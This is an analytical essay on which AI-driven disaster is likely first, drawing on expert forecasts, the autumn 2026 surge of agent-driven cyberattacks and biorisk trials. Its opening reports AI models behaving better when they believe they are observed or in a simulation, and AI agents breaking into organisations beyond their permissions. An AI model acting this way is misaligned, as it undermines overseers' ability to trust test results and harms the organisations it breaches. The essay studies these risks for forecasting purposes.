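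Still, some of the results should worry people who rely on tests to find patient systems. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. In a simulation of its incident, two newer Claude models took harmful actions less often, and when they did, they had first stated that the environment was simulated. They might have behaved better in a real one, and Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions either way. If a model's behaviour depends on whether it treats a situation as real, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use, even when the model has no secret plan.

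Developers will also respond to the failures they see. OpenAI and Anthropic are training models to stop when a task is impossible and to stay within their permissions, which should reduce the kind of break-in seen in 2026. But if a future system had long-term aims, training it after each clumsy attempt to pursue them could either remove the aims or only teach it to be less clumsy. In both cases, the system might behave equally well for the next few years.

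## What forecasters and expert panels predict

The arguments for misuse, accidents and misaligned action describe how a disaster could happen, but they don't give probabilities. Two research teams have asked large groups of people for estimates. Neither team asked directly which kind of harm would come first, so we can infer something about the order from their results only if we know what each group was estimating.

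### The LEAP forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a repeated survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). For the ninth wave, between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it questioned AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The first waves included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

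The institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Assuming such an event does happen, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying each group's two answers gives a rough overall probability for each date.

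| Date | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2031 | 16% | 18% |
| By 2035 | 31% | 35% |
| By 2050 | 62% | 70% |

The first two rows are approximate because the product of two medians isn't necessarily the median of the products. Suppose three forecasters give chances of 30%, 62% and 90% by 2050, and think that 25%, 10% and 60% of that chance, respectively, falls before 2031. The medians are 62% and 25%, which multiply to about 16%. But the forecasters' individual chances for the period before 2031 are 7.5%, 6% and 54%, and the median of those is 7.5%.

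Taken at face value, the experts' figures imply a 3 to 4% chance of a disaster each year until 2031, about 5% a year from then to 2035, and about 4% a year afterwards. The yearly risk is surprisingly flat for a technology that most people expect to become far more capable and more widely used. Forecasters may expect defences to keep up, or they may think that if AI gets to 2035 without a disaster, it was probably safer than they had feared.

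Forecasters most commonly expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next. Fewer expected it to come from transport accidents or from people deliberately weaponising AI.

The panel's top tier contains a kind of accident and a kind of attack, and so does its lowest, so the panel did not simply put misuse first. It did not rank misaligned action separately, though an AI agent's break-in at a power company on its own initiative might count as a cyberattack.

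The ranking also reflects what forecasters mentioned most, which can differ from what they thought most likely. Suppose nine in ten forecasters mention grid failures and give them a 10% chance, while four in ten mention engineered diseases and give them 30%. If forecasters who don't mention a risk give it zero, engineered diseases have the higher average probability (12% against 9%) despite fewer mentions. To work out which domain comes first, we would need each domain's share of the expected events above the threshold, and mention counts are a poor estimate of that.

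LEAP's forecasters also considered a much larger catastrophe, one that kills over a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. The median expert gave AI a 1% chance of causing this by 2050 if progress is slow, and 5% if progress is rapid. This death toll is 16 million times the lower threshold, for which the forecast was 62%. The drop in probability implies that AI catastrophes become only 1.5 to 1.9 times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, whereas terrorist attacks become about 24 times rarer and epidemics about five times rarer.

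This comparison is crude, partly because an event can meet the lower threshold through financial damage alone. Still, it implies a heavier tail than any curve researchers have fitted to past attacks, epidemics or data breaches. Forecasters seem to picture the worst AI catastrophe as a different kind of event, rather than a larger power cut or bombing, so we may learn little about it from the disasters they expect first.

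### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 AI experts from 37 countries on 24 risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

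Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was over the next five years. MIT FutureTech, the group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, has published the full scale, which covers ten kinds of harm. These are three of them:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
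|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

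If a risk could do several kinds of harm, the experts were to use the highest level that applied. The scale has no level for a $50 billion loss. The team first set the threshold for a catastrophic loss at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some risks already cost more than that every year.

The scale isn't designed to identify the first disaster as LEAP defines it. An event that kills fifty people falls in the middle of the "substantial" level, which also includes an event that kills one person. The study is more informative about catastrophes. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing one by late 2030 if governments and organisations do nothing extra about AI ("business as usual"). They also estimated the chance assuming pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger.

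| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Under 10% |

Apart from misalignment, these risks are also the top five by average severity. The researchers calculate this average by numbering the severity levels from one to five and weighting each by its probability. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic scores 2.55. The top five all score between 3.44 and 3.49, too close for their order to mean much.

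The table doesn't clearly rank misuse above misaligned action. Misuse is at 21% and misaligned action at 17%, but the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks alone runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes 17%. The top risk in the table, "dangerous capabilities", doesn't separate the two either, because it covers an AI system's power to cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. An AI system that helped a terrorist make a disease could count under either of the top two headings.

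Ordinary mistakes rank lower here than in LEAP. "Overreliance and unsafe use", which includes trusting AI too much in critical situations, came 20th by severity. LEAP's forecasters often named infrastructure errors, but the two panels may be ranking disasters of different sizes, so their results don't necessarily conflict. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance rose to eighth.

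### Why the two panels' numbers clash

LEAP's answers imply a very roughly 16% chance of a disaster from any AI source by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave single risks a more than 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, even though their threshold for a catastrophe, when measured by deaths, is 20,000 times higher. If both groups meant the same kind of harm, these estimates would contradict each other, because a larger disaster from one source can't be more likely than a smaller one from any source.

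Part of the gap comes from what the experts were told to assume. LEAP's forecasters could allow for new laws and better defences, but the "business as usual" scenario rules them out. When the experts assumed pragmatic efforts instead, their highest figures for any single risk fell to 12%, which is below LEAP's total, although their threshold was still mostly higher.

The Delphi threshold for catastrophe is also easier to reach than the death toll suggests, because a global loss of privacy would count even if nobody died. An expert could therefore give 20% while thinking almost entirely of financial losses or surveillance, although Axios reported the results as a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions".

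The harm can also build up over many events. LEAP's median expert expects losses reported to the FBI from cyber-enabled crime to reach $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progress is slow. At that pace, cumulative losses from 2026 onward would pass $100 billion during 2029. AI would cause only part of this, but a Delphi expert could reasonably add up many small losses that LEAP's question excludes.

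The studies also combined their experts' answers differently, since the Delphi figures are means and LEAP's are medians. If seven experts say 5% and three say 60%, the median is 5% but the mean is 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed sharply about catastrophic outcomes, so a few very worried people may account for much of the result. When most answers are high, a few low ones can pull the mean below the median. A question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction that...*, is about a malfunction that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In January 2025 the median forecast was 75% and the mean was 64%.

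The choice of experts probably matters too. Some had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues. Experts also rated only their own specialities, which could have strengthened this effect. The five boxes may also have pushed the numbers up, since someone with no idea what will happen might put 20 points in each. Even with pragmatic efforts, experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, including exposure to toxic content and AI that performs worse for some groups. It's hard to believe they had a specific route to global catastrophe in mind for each risk.

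Better calibration among superforecasters may not explain the rest of the difference. (When a well-calibrated forecaster calls things 20% likely, they happen about 20% of the time.) Saeri and colleagues say that domain experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes, but the experts in LEAP gave a lower figure than the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 forecasts made in 2022 and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Those forecasts covered short-term questions, so the result doesn't settle which group is better at judging rare catastrophes, but it gives no good reason to dismiss experts as a group.

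In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 40% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032. This is more than twice LEAP's implied figure, even though the event is larger and excludes deliberate attacks. Only 41 people had made a forecast, and a broad reading of "malfunction" could explain some of the difference. If they are right, the case for an accident coming first is much stronger than LEAP's forecasts imply.

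Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI don't come from any validated model. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP. A fifty-death event is better suited to forecasting than extinction, because there are records of past power cuts and cyberattacks and the forecast can eventually be checked. But nobody has a historical rate for power cuts and cyberattacks in which AI makes a material difference, so LEAP's 62% is still mostly judgement.

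For the first serious disaster, LEAP's figures deserve more weight than the Delphi figures because they refer to a single event of the right size. The Delphi figures can't be combined into a total because the categories overlap and one catastrophe could lead to another. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against combining them for this reason. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

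### Forecasts that have already had an answer

A few narrower questions about AI disasters have resolved, and both of those below resolved No. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs in some...* (2023) asked whether a major cyberattack would use large language models (LLMs) in an important way before January 1, 2025. The final forecast from 132 people was 0.4%. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely...* (Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The final forecast from 84 people was 0.5%.

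The most detailed of the three is RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption...* (2025). It opened on December 19, 2025, and covered attacks before July 1, 2026. To count, an attack had to disrupt critical infrastructure in one of 19 G20 countries, with AI playing a substantial part, and a credible body, such as a government or a large security company, had to link it to a state. A two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could count as disruption. The final combined forecast from 67 people was a 4% chance of such an attack.

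These results count against anyone who was sure that such attacks would come quickly. Someone who gave each of the three an independent 80% chance would have put the chance of three Nos below 1%. The results are much less useful for comparing moderate forecasts. If one person gave the RAND question 4% and another gave it 20%, a No is only 1.2 times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher. It would take about 17 independent questions like this, all resolving No, to favour the lower forecast by twenty to one.

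The published percentages are also the last ones before each question closed. On December 31, 2024, forecasters could easily say a major attack was unlikely, because only hours remained. Forecasts made when the questions opened would better test whether people can predict such attacks.

A question can also resolve No because of how it treats evidence. The RAND question counted only attacks that had been linked to both AI and a state, and it excluded criminal gangs and pure espionage. Its background notes mention a survey in which half of the respondents at critical infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year, so hostile use of AI can be common without producing an event that qualifies. The wave of AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 came after all three deadlines, and it would not have counted for the RAND question anyway, because gangs carried it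 out and the question required a state attacker.

Asking forecasters about losses of several sizes would give them more feedback before the first large disaster, because people could check the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes one such project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of 10% of humanity. They put the chance of deaths on roughly that largest scale at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, broadly in line with LEAP's experts.

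### Whether it has already happened

No publicly known event up to early December 2026 clearly meets LEAP's threshold. In October, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard paper on AI-enabled terrorism, discussed the first major attack as something people might still prevent. He defined such an attack as one causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). That threshold is easier to meet than LEAP's. Accounts of the outages and extortion attacks in November describe failed services and stolen data, with nothing close to 50 deaths.

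GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* puts the damage from NotPetya, plausibly the costliest cyberattack ever, at about $10 billion, and the damage from WannaCry, another 2017 computer worm, at about $1 billion. GovAI thinks worst-case versions of the two could have cost around $100 billion.

Deaths are less certain. People have died after long conversations with chatbots, but these deaths don't form a single event. Military deaths are harder to classify. If a commander used AI to choose a target and the strike killed fifty people, some would call this an AI-driven event and others would attribute the deaths to the commander. LEAP's forecasters named AI-assisted military systems as a likely source of such events, so on a loose reading the first one could have happened without anyone recording it as an AI disaster.

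The lack of a clear case since the survey closed in June is very weak evidence that the forecasts were too high, because at 3 to 4% a year, the chance of a disaster in those six months was under 2%. Incidents below the threshold may be a better reason to revise the forecasts. LEAP's forecasters answered a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and before anyone outside the companies knew how often AI agents had entered real organisations' systems.

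## Barriers to entry and the number of motivated actors

Forecasters have to guess how often people will use AI to cause a disaster, because no past record contains that rate. The guess is easier to check in pieces. For any kind of misuse,

successful attacks per year = M × s × a × p

M is the number of people with a motive, s is the share of them who try in a given year, a is the number of attempts each person who tries makes, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose 1,000 people want to break into banks' computers. One in ten tries this year, each of them makes 20 attempts, and one attempt in 50 works. That gives 40 break-ins. Multiplying those 40 by the share of break-ins that exceed the threshold gives the number of disasters.

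AI could raise any of the four factors, and the effects multiply. If it doubles the chance of success, lets each attacker make ten times as many attempts, and doubles the number of people who try, successes rise fortyfold. The factors also affect one another. Most people don't attempt something they expect to fail at, so a tool that makes success more likely will probably raise the share who try. But attackers compete for the same victims, so each extra attempt may achieve less than the one before.

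### Fraud, cyberattack and biological attack

In fraud, AI mostly raises the number of attempts per person. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied how criminals were adopting AI, using a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. AI had made the most difference where criminals already automated their work, as with social media bots and some romance scams. Skill was not much of a barrier before AI, because beginners could use ready-made tools, which they found more useful than AI coding assistants. Dull work, such as managing customers and turning stolen goods into cash, holds many criminal businesses back.

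Serious cyberattacks used to require rarer skills. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that people with those skills were scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only automated scanning. He told Help Net Security (*ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, 2026) that AI agents are cheap enough to use for examining any organisation closely, so being small or obscure no longer protects anyone. If he's right, AI increases the number of attempted attacks and also changes who the victims are.

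A biological attack takes so much work that hardly anyone could make more than a few attempts, with or without AI. AI would mainly raise the chance of success, and might persuade people to try when they would otherwise have given up.

### Why most attackers want money

People in Switzerland reported 34,789 cyber incidents to the government in the first half of 2024, and 23,104 of them were attempted scams, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland issues cyber threat report every 8.5 minutes*. Scammers contact huge numbers of people, so these reports overstate the number of scammers. But money is a far more common motive than a wish for mass death. It also keeps people attacking, because a successful theft funds the next one and pays specialists who sell tools and access. Mass murderers usually die or go to prison after one attack, and supplying them isn't lucrative.

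The profit motive also limits the harm. An extortion gang wants victims who can still pay and police who have more urgent cases, so an attack that killed fifty patients would hurt its business.

Thieves could cause the first disaster even if they don't want to kill anyone. Suppose 100,000 criminals each make ten cyberattacks a year, and one attack in ten million kills fifty people, perhaps by disabling a hospital at a critical moment. That would cause one such disaster every ten years on average. Suppose also that 100 people want to kill at least fifty strangers with a disease, one in a hundred of them tries in a given year, and one attempt in twenty works. That would cause one disaster every twenty years on average. In this invented example, the thieves are twice as likely to cause the first disaster.

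If AI multiplies the thieves' attacks by ten and the extra attacks are as dangerous as the old ones, the thieves cause a disaster every year instead of every ten years. If the extra attacks fall on shops and small firms, where an attack is a hundred times less likely to kill fifty people, the thieves cause a disaster about every nine years. The number of attacks is the same in both cases, so we can't tell which case we are in by counting attacks.

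### The attacks of autumn 2026

The teams at the Israeli security company Sygnia had no time left on October 29, 2026, so the company turned away as many hacking victims that day as it had in the first six months of the year, according to its chief executive, Guy Segal.

Sygnia was one of 16 firms that Reuters surveyed about October. Most reported steep rises in breaches, and many put the increase at 30 to 100%, compared either with October 2025 or with the rest of 2026, as The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, describes this as a doubling, but that is only the top of the range. These are some of the individual answers:

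| Firm | October 2026 |
|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Five times as many calls from regular customers for response teams |
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks as a year earlier |
| Cisco | More than twice its average for 2026 |
| Kroll | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam | Up by about two thirds, over differing periods |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% on a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% on a year earlier, with severe incidents level |
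| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% on a year earlier |
| Sophos | Flat, though billable hours rose 23% |
| Huntress | Flat |

Calls for help are the weakest of these measures. A company that Sygnia turns away will probably call several competitors, so several firms can count the same break-in.

Rapid7's answer may be the most informative about the order of disasters. If total incidents rose 41% and severe ones didn't rise, the severe share fell by about 29%. In older records of terrorism and data breaches, the number of large events grew in proportion to the total. Rapid7's October figures would be an exception, but one month at one company is weak evidence.

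In the largest loss that month, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on the day Sygnia stopped taking new cases. Reuters doesn't say that they used AI. About 17 thefts of that size would total $100 billion.

Governments reported a surge too. On November 30 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an advisory about agentic offensive frameworks, tools that use AI agents to automate stages of an attack. These tools include ARTEX, which the FBI had warned about two weeks earlier. CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson wouldn't say how many federal agencies were affected. Greig also lists recent breaches at the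 FBI, the CIA and several federal departments, but doesn't attribute all of them to AI.

According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA thinks agentic AI tools let attackers work faster, target more organisations and try a greater variety of routes, without changing their tactics or the weaknesses they exploit. On this account, the tools increase the number of attempts each person makes.

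On November 26, the Swiss government's cyber security centre said it had confirmed five attacks with AI agents, all reported in the previous few days. Attackers got into systems in four of them. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded, but none caused a major outage (Constantin, 2026, *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*). CNA's *AI agents used in five cyber attacks in Switzerland, government says* names electricity, water and telecoms providers as targets. Constantin gives these only as examples of what Switzerland counts as critical infrastructure, so it isn't clear that anyone attacked a water or power company.

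*Zehn KI-Cyberangriffe in der Schweiz bestätigt*, HeadTopics' summary of a Swiss news report, lists ten attacks, three of them successful. This can't be a simple update of the earlier count, because that count had more successes.

Elsewhere in Europe the evidence is less precise. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) relays a British agency's report of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and an Italian bulletin about agents that broke into a large number of systems within hours. It also cites a Swiss figure showing that the number of AI attack tools freely available online had nearly doubled since October. That figure does not measure how many people had used the tools.

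### Many attempts, few successes

Success rates look very different when investigators can count the failures. In October a Chinese-aligned group used ARTEX after compromising customers of the cloud backup provider ConnectWise. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that the attackers gained access to more than 2,250 downstream organisations, but The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026) describes these as attempted sign-ins. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) says the security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised organisations, which is about 7% of the 2,250.

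Another Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine, or around 4%. The Swiss figure of four in five is probably so much higher because victims are more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt.

An AI tool with a low success rate can still increase harm if it makes many more attacks possible. A group that attacks ten targets a year and succeeds half the time breaks into five. If AI lets the group attack 200 a year and the success rate drops to 4%, it breaks into eight.

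### Newly found flaws and alarming figures

Some of the rise may come from newly discovered software flaws. In October researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and some European governments took sites offline. Adam Marre, Arctic Wolf's security chief, told KSL's *Expert* that attackers had found orders of magnitude more flaws in 2026 than in either of the previous two years.

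A new flaw raises attackers' chance of success until the owner installs the fix. So if new flaws caused most of the October surge, it should fade as organisations install the fixes, unless AI keeps finding new flaws just as fast. If attacks took less money or effort, the numbers would stay high even with few new flaws.

The official accounts mostly support the explanation that attacks have become easier, since CISA and British and Swiss officials all describe attackers exploiting old and familiar weaknesses. But Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had allegedly used Cairn, a framework similar to ARTEX, to discover a previously unknown flaw while breaking into universities in Asia. No published figures show how much each cause contributed to the October rise.

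Most of the figures also come from companies that sell protection. Hughes and colleagues warn that security firms have clear incentives to present small experiments with AI as a major trend. Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Kroll, the three firms in a Hindustan Times account of the surge, all stand to gain from alarm. However, turning away paying customers costs money, and The Business Times names many firms with the same problem. Demand for help has probably risen a lot, partly because frightened companies call sooner. Sophos and Huntress also sell security, so their flat figures are more believable.

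### New attackers or busier ones

The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. If many such people use it this way, AI is increasing the number of attackers. An FBI official made a milder claim in June 2024, saying that AI could take a beginner to an intermediate level, according to FedScoop's *AI fuels rise in attacks from ‘unsophisticated threat actors’* (2024).

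Hughes and colleagues found almost the opposite. In the underground communities they studied, AI mostly helped people who were already skilled. Their paper came out in March 2026, four months before ARTEX's release, and much of it concerns chatbots and coding assistants, which still need a user who understands their answers. A tool that plans and carries out an intrusion itself could be far more useful to a beginner.

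But the FBI's sentence is about what the tool makes possible, not how many beginners have used it. The best-identified users are espionage groups that Microsoft and CrowdStrike link to China, and these groups were not beginners. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and one gang can run several, so the number of new criminals can't be inferred from the number of panels.

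The evidence that individual attackers are doing more is better. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant says a team of a few people can now reach hundreds of organisations. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The attackers mostly used ARTEX and stole about 8.2 million records.

If AI mainly makes existing attackers busier, attacks per gang should now rise faster than the number of gangs. That would be a change from 2020 to 2025, when growth in the extortion cases that Orange Cyberdefense counted came mainly from new gangs.

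### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

Biological attack has a much higher barrier, and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, is the best-documented group to run into it. The cult wanted to kill on a huge scale, and it had tens of thousands of followers, trained scientists, its own laboratories and plenty of money. It attempted several biological attacks in the early 1990s, but as far as anyone knows they killed nobody.

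For the 2011 Center for a New American Security study *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed imprisoned former members of the cult. They concluded that the cult had trouble both making biological weapons and spreading them. Written knowledge was not enough, because much laboratory skill is tacit, learned by practice and often from someone who already has it. The cult's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund a weapons programme, but hard to judge honestly whether the programme was working.

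An AI system might have helped by answering questions the members didn't dare ask an outside expert, and perhaps by telling them why an attempt had failed. It couldn't have done the physical work for them or made their leader listen to bad news.

After its biological weapons failed, Aum killed people with chemical weapons in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult prepared the subway attack in a hurry as the police closed in, and its haste probably saved many lives. So a barrier in one domain may only push a determined group towards another, where a cruder weapon can still kill dozens.

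### Testing novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can supply the practical skill that Aum lacked. The study recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked alone on tasks that stood in for the main steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so those filters can't explain the result.

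Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, or 5.2%. Of the 76 without it, five did, or 6.6%.

That difference is far too small to show that AI made people perform worse. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. The researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

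The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

The trial was in some ways easier than a real project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. In other ways it was harder, since a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at night and ask friends for help. AI models have also improved a great deal since the trial.

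The result still counts against the strongest version of Amodei's fear about disturbed loners, at least for 2025 models, because AI didn't give these novices an expert's abilities. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Someone with a few years of training could do both, so AI may most help people who are already close to succeeding. There are far fewer of them than novices, and most have more to lose.

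### What experts expect for epidemics

For its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

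If the rate stays constant, that shortens the expected wait from about 330 years to 67. Most of the experts didn't expect AI to pass the test until after 2030, but the institute found that a model had apparently done so by April 2025. The experts thought that safeguards on AI models, together with compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, would bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

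The fivefold figure for yearly risk and the 1.4-fold figure for novices' success measure different things. The experts were estimating the product of all four factors for everyone who might cause an epidemic, including trained biologists. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the number of attempts would have to grow about 3.6-fold for yearly risk to rise fivefold.

The experts may also have expected too much from a model that does well on a written test. A separate group of forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed in Hong and colleagues' trial. Both figures were too high, and the large advantage for AI didn't appear. These errors are a reason to treat 1.5% as a rough upper guess for the models of 2025, but a weaker reason for doubt about later models, which may be better at guiding a beginner through practical work.

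### Serious attackers or more small attacks

The evidence up to early December 2026 suggests that lower barriers to cyberattack have mostly led to more attacks of the same kinds. Rapid7 saw no increase in severe incidents, CISA saw no new tactics, and Switzerland had no major outages. Nobody has shown that large numbers of beginners are now carrying out attacks that only states could before.

Attacks on small targets can still cause serious harm. A rural hospital or a town's water utility may have stayed safe for years despite poor security only because no skilled attacker had time for it. If AI agents now examine every such place closely, deaths could rise even if no more people want to kill than before. Attackers had already targeted water and power facilities in July 2026.

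A gang can steal data within hours, but a group that wants to damage machinery may stay inside a network for months before it acts. So after two months of mostly minor incidents, we can't rule out that some of the autumn's break-ins were preparation for something worse.

Better counts would help settle this. If many security firms used one fixed definition of a severe incident, they could check whether severe incidents rise in proportion to the total. Police could publish how many of the people they arrest had any record of hacking before 2026. American AI companies can look for novices in their own records, but they would miss the many attackers who use Chinese models, which the FBI found were the most common in the ARTEX systems it analysed.

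Waiting to count biological attacks would be reckless, so the best evidence will come from more trials. If AI really doubled novices' success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A trial with people who have a year or two of laboratory training might be even more informative, since a working biologist with a grudge is more likely to be a danger than a complete beginner.

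## Speed of feedback and the order in which skills arrive

AI should get good at hacking before it gets good at laboratory work, because hacking gives faster feedback. Someone who tries a password on a login page finds out within seconds whether it works, while someone working with living cells may wait two weeks for a result and then not know why the experiment failed. Quick answers let an attacker make more attempts and improve between them. They also help AI developers, who can train a skill more easily when a computer can check the results.

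### Attempts per year

An AI agent that needs three hours to try an attack and see the result can make about 2,900 attempts a year if it runs day and night. A laboratory worker whose experiments take two weeks can make 26. Suppose each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success. The agent then has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in a year, and the laboratory worker has a less than 3% chance. To match the agent, the laboratory worker would need an 11% chance of success in each experiment.

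Learning widens the gap. Suppose the agent and the laboratory worker both start with a one in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt, and what they learn from each failure multiplies that chance by 1.05. The chance reaches one in ten after about 95 attempts, which take the agent 12 days and the laboratory worker more than three and a half years.

Real attackers rarely get this many tries at one target, because a company will usually block them after hundreds of failed logins. But they can spread their attempts over many targets. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw something like this in autumn 2026. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, which relays a TechCrunch story, attackers' autonomous tools searched for systems exposed to the internet and rapidly tried lists of weak passwords. The centre warned that such tools can find in minutes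 a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years.

A laboratory can also run many experiments at once. But a hundred dishes started on the same day all give their results two weeks later, so the worker still gets only 26 chances a year to learn from a mistake.

### Why hacking is easier to train

Reinforcement learning requires scoring a huge number of attempts. Hacking exercises are simple to score because the designer can hide a piece of text, called a flag, in the target system and check whether the model finds it. Suppose a developer wants a million scored attempts and can run 1,000 at a time. The job takes a week if each attempt lasts ten minutes, but 38 years if each is a two-week experiment.

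Speed of feedback is a plausible explanation for AI's uneven skills, but other causes probably contribute. Developers have enormous amounts of code to train on and can sell coding assistants, and a language model can't do physical work on its own. Robots and simulations could speed up some laboratory feedback, though cells would still need time to grow.

### How fast hacking skill is growing

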